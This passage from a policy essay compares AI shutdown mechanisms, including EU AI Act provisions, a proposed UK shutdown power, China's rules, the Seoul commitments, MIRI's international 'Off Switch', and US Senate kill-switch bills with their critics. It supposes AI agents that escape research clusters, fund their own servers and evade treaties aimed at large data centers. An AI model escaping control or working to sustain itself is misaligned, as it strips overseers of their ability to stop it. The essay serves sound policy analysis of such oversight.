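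Article 14 resembles the industrial rule that a plant must have a manual stop, but it gives that stop to the organization using the AI. It probably would not cover an agent that did freelance design work to pay for its servers, because that is not a high-risk use. Mondaq notes that European authorities can also sometimes order a high-risk system withdrawn. It is unclear how this would work if the AI ran outside the EU. Under Article 93, the Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and can fine a provider that refuses. The provider would still have to carry out the withdrawal.

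The UK amendment goes further on the operator test. Mondaq reports that one member of Parliament proposed adding it to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It would let the government order the shutdown of an AI system, or of a data center running one, if there were reasonable grounds to believe the technology was compromised and likely to harm people or cause large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure. If the AI company rented its computing power, the data center's owner could cut it off without the company's help. If the company owned the data center, the shutdown would again depend on its cooperation. The word "compromised" suggests that somebody has broken into the system, so the power might not cover an AI that went wrong by itself.

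China's interim rules for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require providers to stop generating illegal content when they find it and allow regulators to order a provider to suspend its service. They mainly address content and apply to services for the public in China, so they exempt a model that a company develops and uses only internally. They therefore offer little protection against an agent that escapes from a research cluster.

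The Seoul commitments of May 2024 are weaker still, although some news reports described them as a kill-switch agreement. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and China's Zhipu, promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. The commitments leave the decision to stop with each company and do not require any mechanism that could force it to.

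### An international Off Switch

National laws have limited power over AI projects in other countries. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (May 2025), by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of MIRI, proposes an international "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional arrangements that governments would need to restrict dangerous AI development and deployment around the world.

Barnett and Scher want governments to build the Off Switch before they need it. The switch could then lead to a "Halt", a coordinated international stop to frontier AI work. They prefer this plan to light regulation, a US national project that races to build advanced AI first, or a standoff in which countries threaten to sabotage each other's projects. They fear these alternatives could lead to a loss of control, misuse or war.

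Governments would need to know where large numbers of AI chips are, monitor the data centers that hold them, and agree on who could order a stop and how to verify it. Governments that disagree about how dangerous AI is might still agree to make these arrangements, because being able to stop does not commit them to stopping.

The Off Switch could pass the operator test when the operator is a private company, because the company's government could force its data centers to close. The test is harder to pass when the operator is a government. If a country's military ran an AI system in its own data center, other countries could detect that the system was still running but might have no peaceful way to stop it. Whether the Off Switch passes the alteration test depends on what physically stops the chips. Fixed limits on computing power could satisfy the judgment test, but a rule against "dangerous"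 AI would require a person or a trained monitor to judge which systems are dangerous.

The Off Switch, like a cutoff at a single data center, is best suited to frontier training runs. A small agent might evade a treaty written for large sites. An early Halt could still help, because it might prevent companies from training models that are much better at escaping and supporting themselves.

### Arguments over a mandate

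In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls it "very unlikely" that the government could use the AI Kill Switch Act quickly enough to stop a cyberattack. He thinks misuse or unexpected problems are far more likely. The act's procedure gives some support to his doubt about speed, since officials have to learn of an incident, consult one another and then wait for the company to act.

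Supporters can reply that the company should be able to act before any order arrives. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI points out that no current law guarantees that it can. The Kiteworks survey suggests that many organizations are unprepared, though few would be large enough for the bill to cover.

Thierer also warns of a "false baseline of safety", in which companies do what the law requires and then stop trying to be safer than their rivals. This is plausible, given that Knight Capital's chief executive had certified the company's risk controls only months before they failed.

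This objection applies to Lieu's bill because the bill does not require regular tests of the switch. Officials must verify a shutdown only after they have ordered one. The bill also excuses a technical defect if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it, so a company whose switch failed in an emergency might avoid a fine by repairing it within that time. Unannounced drills would answer much of Thierer's objection without giving the government any more power to shut systems down.

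Paul's main objection is that a mandate could affect AI throughout the economy. Anews quotes Paul asking whether doctors would need to build a kill switch into software that analyzes prescriptions. Lieu's bill would not require this, because a medical practice does not sell AI and earn $500 million a year from it. Kennedy's bill covers anyone selling an "advanced" model, so whether it would require this depends on how it defines "advanced". Under either bill, a doctor using someone else's model could still lose access to it, so backup arrangements matter more than who has to install the switch.

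Paul proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligent AI and possible safeguards, and told reporters it would be "crazy" to regulate a whole industry in one day on the Senate floor, according to Fox News. Kennedy rejected the committee as another delay. He called the bill imperfect but necessary, because lawmakers would otherwise never get off their "ice cold, lazy butts", according to The New York Sun's *Rand Paul Spikes Kennedy’s Bill To Mandate AI ‘Kill Switches’*. Paul's caution is reasonable because passing a bill by unanimous consent would leave little chance to fix its definitions, but so is Kennedy's concern about delay, since Fox News notes that senators met technology executives to plan AI legislation three years ago and have added no guardrails since.

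The economic dispute is about whether a switch would slow American companies. Thierer argues that US law does not govern Chinese systems and that strict rules could put American developers at a disadvantage, as happened with commercial drones, where China was more permissive and came to dominate the market. Mark Beall of The AI Policy Network, which supports the bill, replies that "Brakes are the reason cars go fast" and expects companies that can monitor and stop their agents to win customers in riskier fields. TechTarget reports that some companies already put similar provisions in their contracts with AI vendors. This supports Beall's view that customers want such controls, but it also suggests that the market may provide some switches without a law.

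Using the shutdown switch would probably cost more than having it, because AI companies can already close accounts and withdraw models. A shutdown as long as the one in June would cost a company about $26 million in revenue if the system earned $500 million a year, and about $2.6 billion if it earned $50 billion. Investors and foreign customers would therefore care a great deal about how often officials ordered shutdowns and how quickly a company could get a mistaken order lifted.

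Thierer also worries that a government could use a kill switch to restrict speech. A 2010 proposal for an emergency "internet kill switch" failed partly because of this fear. Lieu's bill makes the concern more concrete because it would require companies to be able to suspend any user whom the secretary identifies as posing a risk of violating the law or the system's terms of service. After a covered incident, an emergency order could include such suspensions, but they would have to be proportionate to the incident.

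Lieu responds to the danger of misuse by saying the bill would give the government "clear authority and process". The bill does provide more process than the June order, including a report to Congress and court review. It also names the secretary and lists the permitted actions, which partly answers Klaassen and Frazier's questions about the use of kill switches. But its broad definition of loss of control gives a future secretary wide freedom to decide when to act. Congress could narrow that definition to serious dangers and remove the reference to terms of service without weakening the government's power to stop an escaped agent.
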